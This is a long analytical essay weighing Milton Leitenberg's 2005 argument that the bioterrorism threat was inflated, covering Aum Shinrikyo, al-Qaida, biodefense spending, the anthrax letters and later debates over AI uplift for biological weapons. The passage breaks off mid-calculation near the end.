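# Milton Leitenberg's case that the bioterrorism threat was inflated, and its use in debates about AI

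## What did Leitenberg claim in 2005, and on what evidence?

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote the monograph *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, which the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute published in December 2005. He argued that American officials and commentators had greatly exaggerated what terrorists could do with biological weapons, and that the American response carried dangers of its own. People who doubt that artificial intelligence will help terrorists make biological weapons now reason in much the same way.

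For most of the twentieth century, biological weapons were a matter for governments. Between 1989 and 1992, Western countries learned that the Soviet Union had built an enormous secret program in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons since 1975. In 1995, UN inspectors confirmed that Iraq had run a program too. The same year, it emerged that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had also tried to make biological agents. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, attention moved almost entirely to people and groups without a government's resources. The US government committed almost $30 billion in response within four years. Douglas Lovelace, the institute's director, wrote in the foreword that it did so with virtually no threat assessment,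 by which he meant a judgment of what identified adversaries intend and are able to do.

Leitenberg worked as a scientist before turning to arms control in 1966, and he published his first papers on biological weapons in 1967. He wrote the first version of the monograph for a conference that the Center for Security Studies in Zurich held in April 2005. The monograph is a sequel to his 2004 book, *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, which Alan Pearson reviewed in "Bioweapons" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2005). The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, recommended the monograph in 2006 as an antidote to "pervasive exaggeration".

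### Disease, state programs and the record of attacks

Leitenberg set out to answer a claim by Bill Frist, a physician and the majority leader of the US Senate. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 27, 2005, Frist said that the "greatest existential threat we have in the world today is biological", by which he meant terrorism. He predicted "an inevitable bio-terror attack" within the next ten years. Tara O'Toole, who headed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh, called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet.

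Leitenberg answered "No. Absolutely not" to the question of whether bioterrorism was the greatest threat in the world, and pointed to diseases that were already killing people. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS together killed about 5 million people a year, and diarrheal diseases killed another 3.5 million. Measles killed 530,000 in 2003, although a vaccine had existed for 40 years. Ordinary influenza killed about 36,000 Americans a year, and World Health Organization officials were warning that a pandemic was overdue.

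The comparison is accurate for 2005, but it is much weaker evidence against Frist's forecast, because death tables can't show a rare catastrophe before it happens. Leitenberg accepted that a terrorist release could be a low-probability, high-impact event, but only if the attackers had a very good product and spread it efficiently in the best conditions. The argument therefore depends on whether any terrorist group could do that.

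Leitenberg looked at governments first, since a terrorist group might get its weapons from one. American officials had counted four countries with offensive biological weapons programs in 1972, ten in 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in July 2001. Leitenberg took four off the list. South Africa had ended its program by 1995, and Iraq had disbanded its own between 1992 and 1995. American and British teams working in Libya in 2003 found that Libya had never had one. In 2004, by his account, the US government withdrew its charge against Cuba. He concluded that the total had fallen by a quarter to a third.

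That subtraction is less reliable than it looks. South Africa and Iraq had stopped years before officials arrived at thirteen, and because officials never named all the countries they were counting, nobody outside government can tell whether those two were still included. The accusations against Libya and Cuba had not held up, so removing them corrects an old overcount and tells us little about a trend. Leitenberg's finding on state assistance is more useful for the question of terrorism. He knew of no case in which a state had helped a non-state actor obtain biological weapons. He also granted that Iraq had hidden its program for years, even while starting production.

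For evidence about terrorists, Leitenberg relied on five databases that researchers compiled in the 1990s and that together cover nearly the whole twentieth century. He insisted on separating categories that other analysts had combined, such as hoaxes, threats, talk of using an agent, purchases of material, attempts and actual use. In 1997, for example, a Pentagon advisory board cited a hoax in Washington as a demonstration of the weapons available to terrorists. Without the hoaxes, very few incidents remain, and the Monterey Institute's compilation lists only one person killed by biological or chemical terrorism in the United States between 1900 and 2000. Most of the real attacks in the databases involved industrial chemicals that anyone could buy, and many were murders committed for personal reasons.

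Leitenberg added two collections of case studies, 28 cases in all. Several of the episodes that journalists and scholars cited most often turned out never to have happened. Only one terrorist group, the Rajneesh commune, had certainly grown a disease-causing organism. In 1984 its members contaminated food with salmonella in The Dalles, Oregon.

A base rate, the past frequency of an event that forecasters start from, is a weak guide when it comes from so few events. In Issues in Science and Technology, Pearson criticized the 2004 book on these grounds, arguing that trends in terrorist ability are hard to make out in so little data. The count of one death also stops just before the anthrax letters of 2001, which Leitenberg set aside as an outlier until investigators could identify the sender.

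Leitenberg used the historical record mainly as evidence that bioterrorism is very difficult, and did not rest his case on the base rate. In 1998 D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist who founded the biodefense center at Johns Hopkins University, had listed four reasons people gave for dismissing bioterrorism. One was that biological weapons had seldom been used, so they would not be used in future. Leitenberg agreed that this reason was invalid and said he knew of nobody who argued it. The only reason on Henderson's list he thought worth debating was the difficulty of the work.

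### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida

Two groups had seriously tried to make biological weapons, and Leitenberg treated them as the best available test of whether terrorists could. One of them, Aum Shinrikyo, worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from 1990 to 1994. It had ample money for equipment and recruited university graduates, but it failed with both agents. The only anthrax it could get was a harmless vaccine strain, and it never had any strain of the organism that produces the toxin.

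A retrospective in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, draws the same lesson. Aum had scientists in its ranks and hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, yet its sarin, a chemical weapon, killed 13 people in a crowded, enclosed space. The article suggests that Bush administration officials who knew this history might have been more skeptical about al-Qaida. Other analysts had read Aum the opposite way, as proof that a private group could pursue such weapons at all.

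Al-Qaida started later and had fewer resources. Its first effort was an attempt to turn a farm insecticide into a nerve gas, on a budget of a few thousand dollars. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, judged it a waste of effort and money. In an April 1999 memorandum, he wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", and he wanted to find a specialist.

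Leitenberg's evidence included papers that US forces recovered near Kandahar in December 2001, which he got partly declassified. They include letters from a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, who collected scientific literature, priced equipment and looked for cultures to buy but would not do the laboratory work himself. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree from a California state university, was given that job. He had several months at most before the American invasion and was arrested in December 2001. According to a captured associate, Sufaat never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. Leitenberg found no evidence in the declassified pages that laboratory work had begun.

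Officials had claimed more than this. In 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that bin Laden "was pursuing" a sophisticated research program. A year later Tenet said that bin Laden "has a sophisticated biological weapons capability". In London, police had arrested a group suspected of making ricin, a plant toxin. Government scientists established within two days that there was no ricin, but a member of their staff told the police that there was. A UN report repeated the error as late as February 2005.

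The strongest evidence against Leitenberg's account came from a presidential commission chaired by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, which reported on March 31, 2005. In its chapter on Afghanistan, *Case Study* (2005), the commission found that al-Qaida's biological program had been "further along" than analysts believed before the war. The program was extensive and well organized, and it had run for two years before September 11. People with special training operated two of its several sites, using commercial equipment. Some reporting indicated that the group had isolated cultures of a dangerous organism, which the commission called only "Agent X".

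Leitenberg doubted that this added much to the papers he had already seen. The commission had written that questions remained about the reliability of its reporting, and one of its members told him to be as skeptical of it as of the intelligence on Iraq. The same commission had concluded, as the Arms Control Association reported, that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Leitenberg also suggested that if analysts had known nothing solid before the invasion, anything they found afterward would look like an advance. This fits the commission's account poorly, because analysts already believed before the war that al-Qaida had "probably" acquired a small quantity of the agent.

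The commission supported Leitenberg on the question that matters most for his thesis, finding that the agencies had been right about al-Qaida's limited ability to cause mass casualties. But it also gives a reason for caution about every argument that infers inability from terrorists' failures. One counterterrorism official told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" the scale of al-Qaida's program and learned of it from a few pieces of paper found in Afghanistan. The invasion then stopped the program while it was still young, so al-Qaida's record is weaker evidence of inability than Aum's four years of unhindered failure. Leitenberg allowed for some of this, writing that his assessment might have to change if more information came out.

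### Whose abilities?

Leitenberg's central inference from these cases was that calling every use of a biological weapon "bioterrorism", as officials had begun to do, made it easy to credit terrorists with things that only states had ever done. He thought forecasters made a similar mistake when they assumed that what is easy for a competent professional would also be easy for a terrorist. An attacker has to obtain a suitable organism, handle it, grow it, store it and spread it. As Leitenberg read the evidence, Aum and al-Qaida had not got past the beginning of that sequence. Iraq's government had failed in its first attempts in the 1970s, despite having a state's money.

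Leitenberg criticized a speech that Senator Frist gave at Harvard in June 2005. Frist said that a few technicians "of middling skill", with a few thousand dollars of equipment, could mount a major biological attack. He also said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled 5,000 tons of specially engineered anthrax a year. Leitenberg replied that this was roughly the amount of all agents combined that Soviet factories could have produced in a year if war had come, and that they never produced that much.

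He found the same confusion in scenario exercises, in which officials role-play their response to an imagined attack. In Dark Winter, which the Johns Hopkins center and its partners ran in June 2001, the organizers assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others, while the historical average is three. Starting from one case, the third round of infection would produce 1,000 new cases at the higher rate and 27 at the lower. He argued that with a rate that high, the players would lose whatever they did.

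Leitenberg's longest critique of an exercise was of Atlantic Storm, which O'Toole's center ran on January 14, 2005. Former ministers and other officials played heads of government while a "radical al-Qaida splinter group" released smallpox in six cities. The organizers had by then corrected the infection rate to three, but in Leitenberg's view they had not explained how such a group could have got the virus, learned to grow it and turned it into a powder. Ken Alibek, once deputy director of the Soviet research organization, told the April 2005 conference that the Soviet program had never made smallpox as a powder. Leitenberg asked the former head of a Western defense laboratory how long it would take just to grow the virus, and was told five years for experienced microbiologists new to viruses and "10 years to never" for less competent people.

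An exercise can be useful even if its scenario is unlikely. Leitenberg acknowledged that the purpose is to test the response, and a hospital learns from a hard case however it arose. His objection has force because the organizers also presented the scenario as realistic. O'Toole called it "very conservative", and a *Washington Post* columnist called it eminently plausible. The players were never told what it assumed about the terrorists.

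When critics pressed O'Toole and her colleague Randall Larsen, they pointed to BACUS, a secret Defense Department project of the late 1990s. They said that about four people, only one of them with any training in biology, had bought equipment over the internet and made a harmless stand-in for anthrax undetected. Leitenberg said the team on site numbered eight to ten, many with postgraduate degrees, including one with a doctorate in microbiology. He added that four or five veteran weapons specialists checked the team's work down to the decimal points, and that most of the team had already done the same work in an earlier project.

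BACUS also had a different purpose. The Pentagon wanted to know whether a hidden laboratory gives off signs that troops could detect, so it needed a team that was certain to succeed. If Leitenberg is right, BACUS shows what well-supervised professionals can do and is almost no evidence of what amateurs can do. But he cites no source for his description of the team. Much of what he reports about classified work comes from private conversations, and readers have to take it on trust.

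### Wein's model

Leitenberg's last major target was a mathematical model. In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a modeler at Stanford's business school, published an estimate that a single terrorist who contaminated the American milk supply with botulinum toxin might poison 568,000 people. Wein acknowledged that three variables in the model were each uncertain by "several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). Leitenberg put the uncertainty at three or more orders for each variable, added these to get nine, and concluded that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion, so possibly nobody would be poisoned.

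Nine is the worst case. Suppose that the result depends on the product of the three variables. Errors then add up on a logarithmic scale, and they reach 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 only if all three run in the same direction, each by the full amount. Independent errors partly cancel. Their combined size is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3² + 3² + 3²) = 3 × √3 ≈ 5.2

That is a factor of about 160,000, which is still enormous but several thousand times smaller than a billion. How low the number of victims could be depends on where Wein's figure falls in the range. If it is at the top, the lowest number is about four. If it is in the middle, the lowest is about 1,400, and the true number could just as well be higher than Wein thought.

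So the arithmetic makes Wein's number unreliable but doesn't show that it is too high. Leitenberg had a better objection: Wein had assumed away the difficulty of obtaining the toxin. The model starts with a terrorist who already has it, either made by following a manual found on jihadist websites or bought on an overseas black market. Leitenberg had obtained the manual and thought an inexperienced person could not make the toxin from it, and he knew of no such market. Aum had failed to make the toxin despite having money and several years to try.

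Leitenberg concluded that the threat had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". There is good evidence of several kinds that it was exaggerated, but he offers less evidence that this was deliberate. He wrote that some people admit to exaggerating because they think governments will not otherwise pay for preparations, but he named none of them.

### The near term and after

Malcolm Dando, a professor at the University of Bradford, had reviewed the open scientific literature a few months before Leitenberg made his case. In *Bioterrorism*, Dando (2005) concluded that terrorists could already carry out a range of attacks with biological agents, but not one that would kill people on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Dando sounds more worried than Leitenberg about small attacks, but they agree about large ones.

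Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity analyst, gave the most serious reply to this argument on February 8, 2005, at *Biodefense*, a hearing of the Senate Subcommittee on Bioterrorism and Public Health Preparedness. He accepted most of the argument but focused on the future threat. Defenses such as new drugs take several years to prepare, he argued, so a government has to plan for the threat it will face when they are ready. Over that period, exactly what terrorists can do today matters less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" put weapons within reach of people who want them.

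Leitenberg replied in one line that "inevitably" is longer than "several" years. Epstein's wording was loose, but pointing this out doesn't answer the planning argument. A defense that takes years to build has to be started before the threat exists, and past failures are weak evidence of how fast the obstacles are shrinking. Pearson had found the same gap in the 2004 book when he reviewed it for Issues in Science and Technology. He agreed that a significant attack was unlikely and would remain so for some time. But he wrote that Leitenberg had hardly considered how advancing technology might raise the odds, beyond remarking that experts had been predicting this for nearly 20 years and that states were better placed to exploit the technology.

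Leitenberg limited his argument to the current threat and the near future. He mentioned several papers on what biotechnology might make possible in later decades but declined to discuss them, saying only that advanced genetic engineering was unlikely to reach real terrorist groups soon. If a group did succeed in working with pathogens, he expected it to use familiar, unmodified ones. He wrote that bioterrorism "may or may not develop into a serious concern in the future".

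## Why did he count the biodefense program among the dangers?

If terrorists were as far from a working weapon as Leitenberg believed, the US government was spending a great deal against a remote danger. Part V of his monograph discusses the drawbacks of that spending. Leitenberg accepted that some of the new biodefense work (government research and preparation to protect people against biological attack) was necessary, but he objected that public discussion had dealt almost entirely with its benefits.

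Civilian biodefense spending was around $150 million a year in 1996 and 1997, when the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum Shinrikyo programs had already come to light. It rose from $414 million in fiscal 2001 to an estimated $7.5 billion in 2005, about 18 times as much. Spending in 2005 may have been unusually high, but even the 2006 civilian budget of $4.2 billion was ten times the 2001 level. Leitenberg thought a threat assessment was needed to decide whether such sums were justified, and he wanted it to compare bioterrorism with other terrorism and with natural disease. The Department of Homeland Security later produced a bioterrorism risk assessment, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, pointed out that it did not show how worried to be about bioterrorism relative to those other threats.

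Leitenberg used counts of grants awarded by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health, to show how the biodefense program affected other research. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University and Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, had compiled the counts. Both were critics of the program, and both looked at grants for research on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates closely because they might be used as weapons. Grants for research on six bacteria classed as select agents rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 in 2001–2004. Grants for research on other disease agents, including those that cause tuberculosis and AIDS, fell by 20 to 50 percent between 1999–2001 and 2002–2004. By 2005 biodefense took more than 35 percent of the institute's budget, and 758 scientists had protested against the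 policy.

The rise is too steep to dispute, but the fall is harder to interpret. A count of grants ignores their size, and Congress voted the biodefense money out of fear of terrorism and might never have voted it for tuberculosis. Influenza was Leitenberg's better example of neglect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had told the health department in 2000 to finish its plan for a flu pandemic, but the plan was still a draft in May 2005. Weeks after hearing an official estimate that a medium-sized pandemic could kill 89,000 to 207,000 Americans, members of Congress from both parties were asking for more money to counter select agents.

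He also thought the research could help spread the weapons it was meant to stop. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, had warned that new pathogens and findings might leak to hostile states or terrorists. Leitenberg worried more about the growth of relevant published science than about a leak, since Aum and al-Qaida had both searched the professional literature of earlier decades. He also expected other governments to start programs like the American one. He compared this to the missile race of the 1950s to 1970s, when American engineers designed warheads to beat American defenses, and defenses to beat American warheads, because they knew their own side's work best, and other countries followed. He assumed that Russia was already running a smaller copy of the biodefense program, but offered no direct evidence.

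### The treaty dispute

Leitenberg's most serious charge was that the United States might be breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I of the treaty lets a country hold biological agents in types and quantities justified by a protective or other peaceful purpose, so a laboratory may grow a pathogen to test a vaccine. It makes no such allowance for weapons or delivery equipment designed for hostile use.

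A secret CIA project called Clear Vision, which built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet, had already come close to that line. Around 1999 Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had advised the government on biological weapons for decades, heard a briefing on the project and said it raised a question of compliance. Another adviser said American intelligence would treat the same work in another country as evidence of an offensive program. The National Security Council let the project go ahead over the objections of the State Department's legal adviser. The United States left Clear Vision and three other projects, including BACUS, out of its annual declarations under the treaty.

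In spring 2004 a briefing on the planned National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center became public. For its "threat assessment", the center's scientists would study in the laboratory what an attacker might make, and the steps from acquiring an agent to dispersing it. This was not the kind of threat assessment that Leitenberg had found missing. He responded in an article written with James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Richard Spertzel, a former deputy director of the Army's biodefense laboratory. They argued that the work might amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other governments would very likely see it that way and respond in kind.

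Homeland Security officials said that the program would be as open as possible and would not breach the treaty, but conceded that biodefense now went further than people would have accepted before the 2001 anthrax attacks. Maureen McCarthy, the department's director of research and development, said that defenders had to know how much of an agent would do harm and how an attacker might deliver it, and that "you can't answer them in a vacuum." Leitenberg replied that the work was not being done in a vacuum, because the treaty applied to it.

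The department's own documents made him more suspicious. In its budget request for 2006, it wrote that the convention prohibits "offensive biological weapons". The treaty doesn't use the word "offensive", and Leitenberg objected that adding it implied that "defensive" biological weapons were legal. In the same passage, the department promised that all the work would be defensive and would comply with the treaty, so the word alone would prove little. But the wording had first appeared in a draft environmental statement in September 2004, and the department kept it after the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation challenged it, citing a 1989 Pentagon document. The department replied that the Pentagon document "has been superseded", but replacing that document could not change the treaty.

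The department had a stronger case for the research itself than Leitenberg allowed. President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons had expressly permitted research into their offensive aspects where defense required it. Leitenberg also read Article I strictly, writing that it forbids even the "development" of a pathogen, although the words about protective purposes qualify that ban too. Testimony from the head of the Army's biodefense laboratory supports Leitenberg's side. He told the Senate in 1989 that making pathogens more virulent or studying how to disseminate them was characteristic of offensive work. Leitenberg gave good reasons for an independent legal review, but he did not establish a violation, and he concluded only that the program "appears to be drifting into" one.

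### Secrecy and oversight

Leitenberg found no government-wide process for checking biodefense projects against the treaty. Pentagon rules required an internal review, but by his account the Pentagon never reviewed BACUS. It also opposed creating a review process under the National Security Council.

Ordinary scientific oversight also had gaps. Since the late 1970s, NIH had required institutions that it funded to do genetic engineering research to set up local biosafety committees. Government laboratories, contractors and hundreds of companies that did not take NIH money did not have to comply. About three dozen companies that did receive NIH biodefense funds had no registered committee, and one study found that many existing committees met haphazardly or not at all. In March 2004 the government announced a national advisory board for research that could be misused. The board did not meet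 until June 2005, and it had no authority over classified work, where Leitenberg expected the worst problems.

Leitenberg worried mainly about treaty compliance, secrecy and what insiders might do with their access. He did not list accidental release among the risks, although it later dominated public argument about biodefense laboratories.

### Did the warnings attract terrorists?

Leitenberg blamed the rhetoric as well as the research. He wrote that exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons. His evidence was an April 1999 memorandum from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Mohammed Atef, another senior al-Qaida leader, about a book al-Zawahiri had been reading. In the fuller text that the Combating Terrorism Center (2010) printed, al-Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had drawn al-Qaida's attention to these weapons by repeatedly worrying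 that they can be "produced simply with easily available materials". He and Atef started their program the next month.

This evidence is unusually direct, because terrorists seldom explain in private where they got an idea. Leitenberg also traced the remark to a November 1997 television appearance in which Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar to represent anthrax. The lines Leitenberg quotes from the memorandum do not mention the broadcast, and he cites a personal communication and a page of his own 2004 book for the connection.

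One memorandum can show that publicity influenced one group, but not that it was the largest cause of terrorists' interest in general. Even al-Qaida's interest has other possible explanations. According to the Long War Journal (2005), an operative known as Abu Khabab had been doing weapons work before the memorandum, either on his own or for an Egyptian militant group. Harmouch (2026) argues that al-Qaida's leaders had long wanted weapons of mass destruction of every kind and that bin Laden called getting them a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests other motives, including frustration with a stalled nuclear effort.

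Aum is a bigger problem for the claim. Its biological work ended in 1994, and Leitenberg dated the start of the American publicity campaign to 1995, so the warnings he complained of cannot have inspired Aum's attempt, the most determined on record.

Al-Qaida's leaders may have wanted some terrible weapon in any case, and American statements may have turned their attention to biology and persuaded them that it would be easy. If this narrower claim is right, officials have reason to be careful about calling such weapons simple to make. They have less reason to say nothing, since a government that wants money for vaccines has to explain in public what they are for.

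### The anthrax letters

When Leitenberg was writing, the only deadly biological attack in recent American history was unsolved. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes at least five envelopes of anthrax spores, mailed in September and October 2001 to two senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. At least 22 people fell ill and five died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. The notes inside read "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to CTC Sentinel, the attacks seemed to President Bush to show that terrorists were now using biological weapons in the United States.

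Leitenberg thought the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters probably came from the American biodefense program. If so, he wrote, the implications "change entirely", because the letters would be little evidence of what a terrorist group could do without a government laboratory. He also suspected that Congress would have voted much less money if it had known this for certain.

The FBI took seven years to settle on a culprit. For a time it publicly treated Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, as a person of interest, but it later cleared him. By 2007 new genetic tests had led investigators to a flask of spores that Bruce Ivins kept at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. They ruled out the other people with access to it and pointed to Ivins's unexplained hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. For a motive, the Justice Department proposed that his life's work looked likely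 to fail "absent an unexpected event". Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the laboratory work. The committee's conclusion is in the title of the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in Ivins's flask, which is consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not properly explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently elsewhere. The committee took no position on anyone's guilt. Arab News reported that the committee heard estimates of two days to several months for preparing the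 spores, so it could not reach a significant conclusion about the sender's skill.

A second review, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), found the genetic tests generally valid but criticized the FBI for having no common standard for developing them. In 2007, an FBI team had recommended experiments to test whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, nobody did them.

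These reservations weaken the genetic link to the flask but not the rest of the case against Ivins. If the FBI is right, Leitenberg's guess was a good one, and the attack that did most to expand the biodefense program came from inside it. The expansion then gave more people access to dangerous pathogens. But the letters also complicate his argument, because they show that one trained person with the right access can kill people and shut down parts of a government, whether or not any terrorist group could do the same.

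### Laboratories and vaccines since 2005

The oversight problem remained after the investigation. In October 2007 GAO's chief technologist gave Congress preliminary findings on the spread of laboratories built to handle dangerous pathogens (Rhodes 2007, *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*). None of the 12 agencies GAO surveyed was responsible for counting all of these laboratories, according to The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps*, so none was responsible for judging their combined risk. Two years later GAO recommended that the national security adviser identify a single body to take charge. In Britain, by contrast, a new laboratory of this kind already needed approval from a central authority.

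Little had changed by 2014. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported GAO's finding that the number of laboratories had grown according to each agency's mission and budget, without any overall strategy. In 2016, after laboratories had shipped live pathogens they believed they had killed, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* again called federal oversight "fragmented and self-policing". These findings support Leitenberg's complaint that nobody was in charge, although the auditors worried more about accidents than about the treaty.

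In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that paused federal funding for experiments likely to make pathogens more dangerous until officials had written a new policy. The order also called for a strategy to cover such research when the government does not fund it. Leitenberg had described a similar gap twenty years earlier.

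The case for biodefense rests partly on the response to the anthrax letters, which relied on a laboratory network built before the attack. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had set up the national network in 1999 with bioterrorism in mind, and in the last three months of 2001 its laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax.

Leitenberg scorned the argument that biodefense pays for itself through "spin-off" benefits to public health. He wrote that such claims had historically been spurious, and that a government could always get the same benefit for a fraction of the cost by paying for it directly. The best counterexample is mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. The US government had supported the development of a safer smallpox vaccine for its emergency stockpile, and in 2019 regulators licensed it against both diseases. When mpox spread internationally in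 2022, health departments could offer the vaccine, and later studies found that it gave substantial protection.

In principle, the government could have paid for an mpox vaccine directly and spent less money. But it probably would not have done so before 2022, when few Americans had heard of the disease. The vaccine existed because officials were preparing for smallpox, an agent that Leitenberg considered far beyond the abilities of any known terrorist group. His rule about spin-offs was therefore too sweeping. Still, a vaccine against a close relative of smallpox is about the most favorable case the rule's critics could choose, and it does not justify 497 grants on six bacteria.

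## How do skeptics of AI-enabled biological uplift use this reasoning?

Much the same dispute has since begun over artificial intelligence, mostly over large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It concerns uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than with resources they already have, such as the internet. At least one person who doubts that these models will give terrorists much uplift cites Leitenberg.

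Al Mauroni, an American analyst of chemical and biological defense, calls Leitenberg's 2005 monograph "still pertinent today" in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He repeats Leitenberg's list of what an attacker has to do. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with some of these steps, but says the articles he is answering always leave out the biggest obstacles. He also repeats Leitenberg's comparison with natural disease, asking how much the government should spend on the remote chance of an attack when a natural pandemic is far more probable.

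Other skeptics draw on Leitenberg only for his reasoning. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote a series of posts against high estimates of biological risk. One of them, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), criticized the philosopher Toby Ord for estimating a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's future by 2100. Thorstad relied on Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expected any real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume. One reader replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have evidence about 2085 yet. Epstein had made a similar point to the Senate in 2005. Thorstad was also disputing the likelihood of an extreme outcome, and an attack could kill a great many people without coming close to destroying humanity's future.

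Two scholars of weapons programs, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, emphasize tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development, "but that possibility remains distant". Most of the essay is about using AI to detect weapons programs. Vogel warns that software is bad at judging tacit skill and inferring intent, which make up much of what Leitenberg wanted a threat assessment to cover. The podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces its guest as a key voice on how poor organization and missing tacit knowledge held back states and terrorists. Leitenberg does not appear to have published anything on AI.

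### Warnings that did not come true

The simplest skeptical argument is that experts have predicted biological attacks before and been wrong. Senator Frist called an attack inevitable within ten years, a period that ended in January 2015. People mailed ricin to President Obama and other officials in 2013, but nobody died, so his forecast came true only if a failed poisoning counts as an attack. In December 2008 a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. But the commission had added "unless the world community acts decisively", which makes the forecast hard to evaluate, because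 its defenders can credit the response with preventing an attack.

Loose wording can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) cites a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts saw a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Al-Qaida's branch in Iraq began setting off chlorine bombs in late 2006. Read literally, the survey's wording covers these bombings, which would make the experts right. But according to the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers, the deaths all came from the blasts, not the chlorine.

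That detail comes from Peter Bergen, the national security analyst who wrote the September 2026 retrospective in CTC Sentinel. Bergen accepts that the threat has been hyped in the past and adds more examples. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. Militants tried to make ricin in Britain in 2003 and in Germany in 2018, and Indian police arrested a doctor with the raw material in 2025. None of them used it. Most of these cases are chemical, so they bear on biology only indirectly, but they extend Leitenberg's record by twenty years with much the same results.

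ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, applied this argument to AI. In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), it recalled that experts had said in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". By early 2024, the research organization RAND had concluded that the current generation of models did not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor, and OpenAI had found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4. ITIF concluded from this that governments should not regulate early.

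ITIF reported the results correctly, but they applied to the models of 2023, and RAND's wording was limited to those. The reversal that ITIF found instructive lasted less than two years. By December 2025, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices (people with little or no laboratory training in biology) cause severe biological harm.

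The AI warnings also differ in kind from Frist's. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps for a large biological attack, if nobody added safeguards. That period ended in 2026 without a known AI-enabled attack on that scale. This does not show that Amodei was wrong, because he had forecast an ability rather than an attack, and developers did add safeguards.

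In two studies, forecasters underestimated what AI models know and overestimated what novices can do with that knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices to finish a set of laboratory tasks with the help of mid-2025 models. About 5 percent did, slightly fewer than in the group with only the internet. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Skeptics of AI uplift can cite the second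 study, and their opponents can cite the first.

### What a quiet record can show

A skeptic may still say that terrorists have had decades to cause a biological catastrophe and haven't. How much this should count depends on how large the claimed risk is. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent for a scenario in which AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test.

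Suppose that the world has gone 25 years without such an epidemic. If the risk is the same each year and the years are independent, the probability of that record is:

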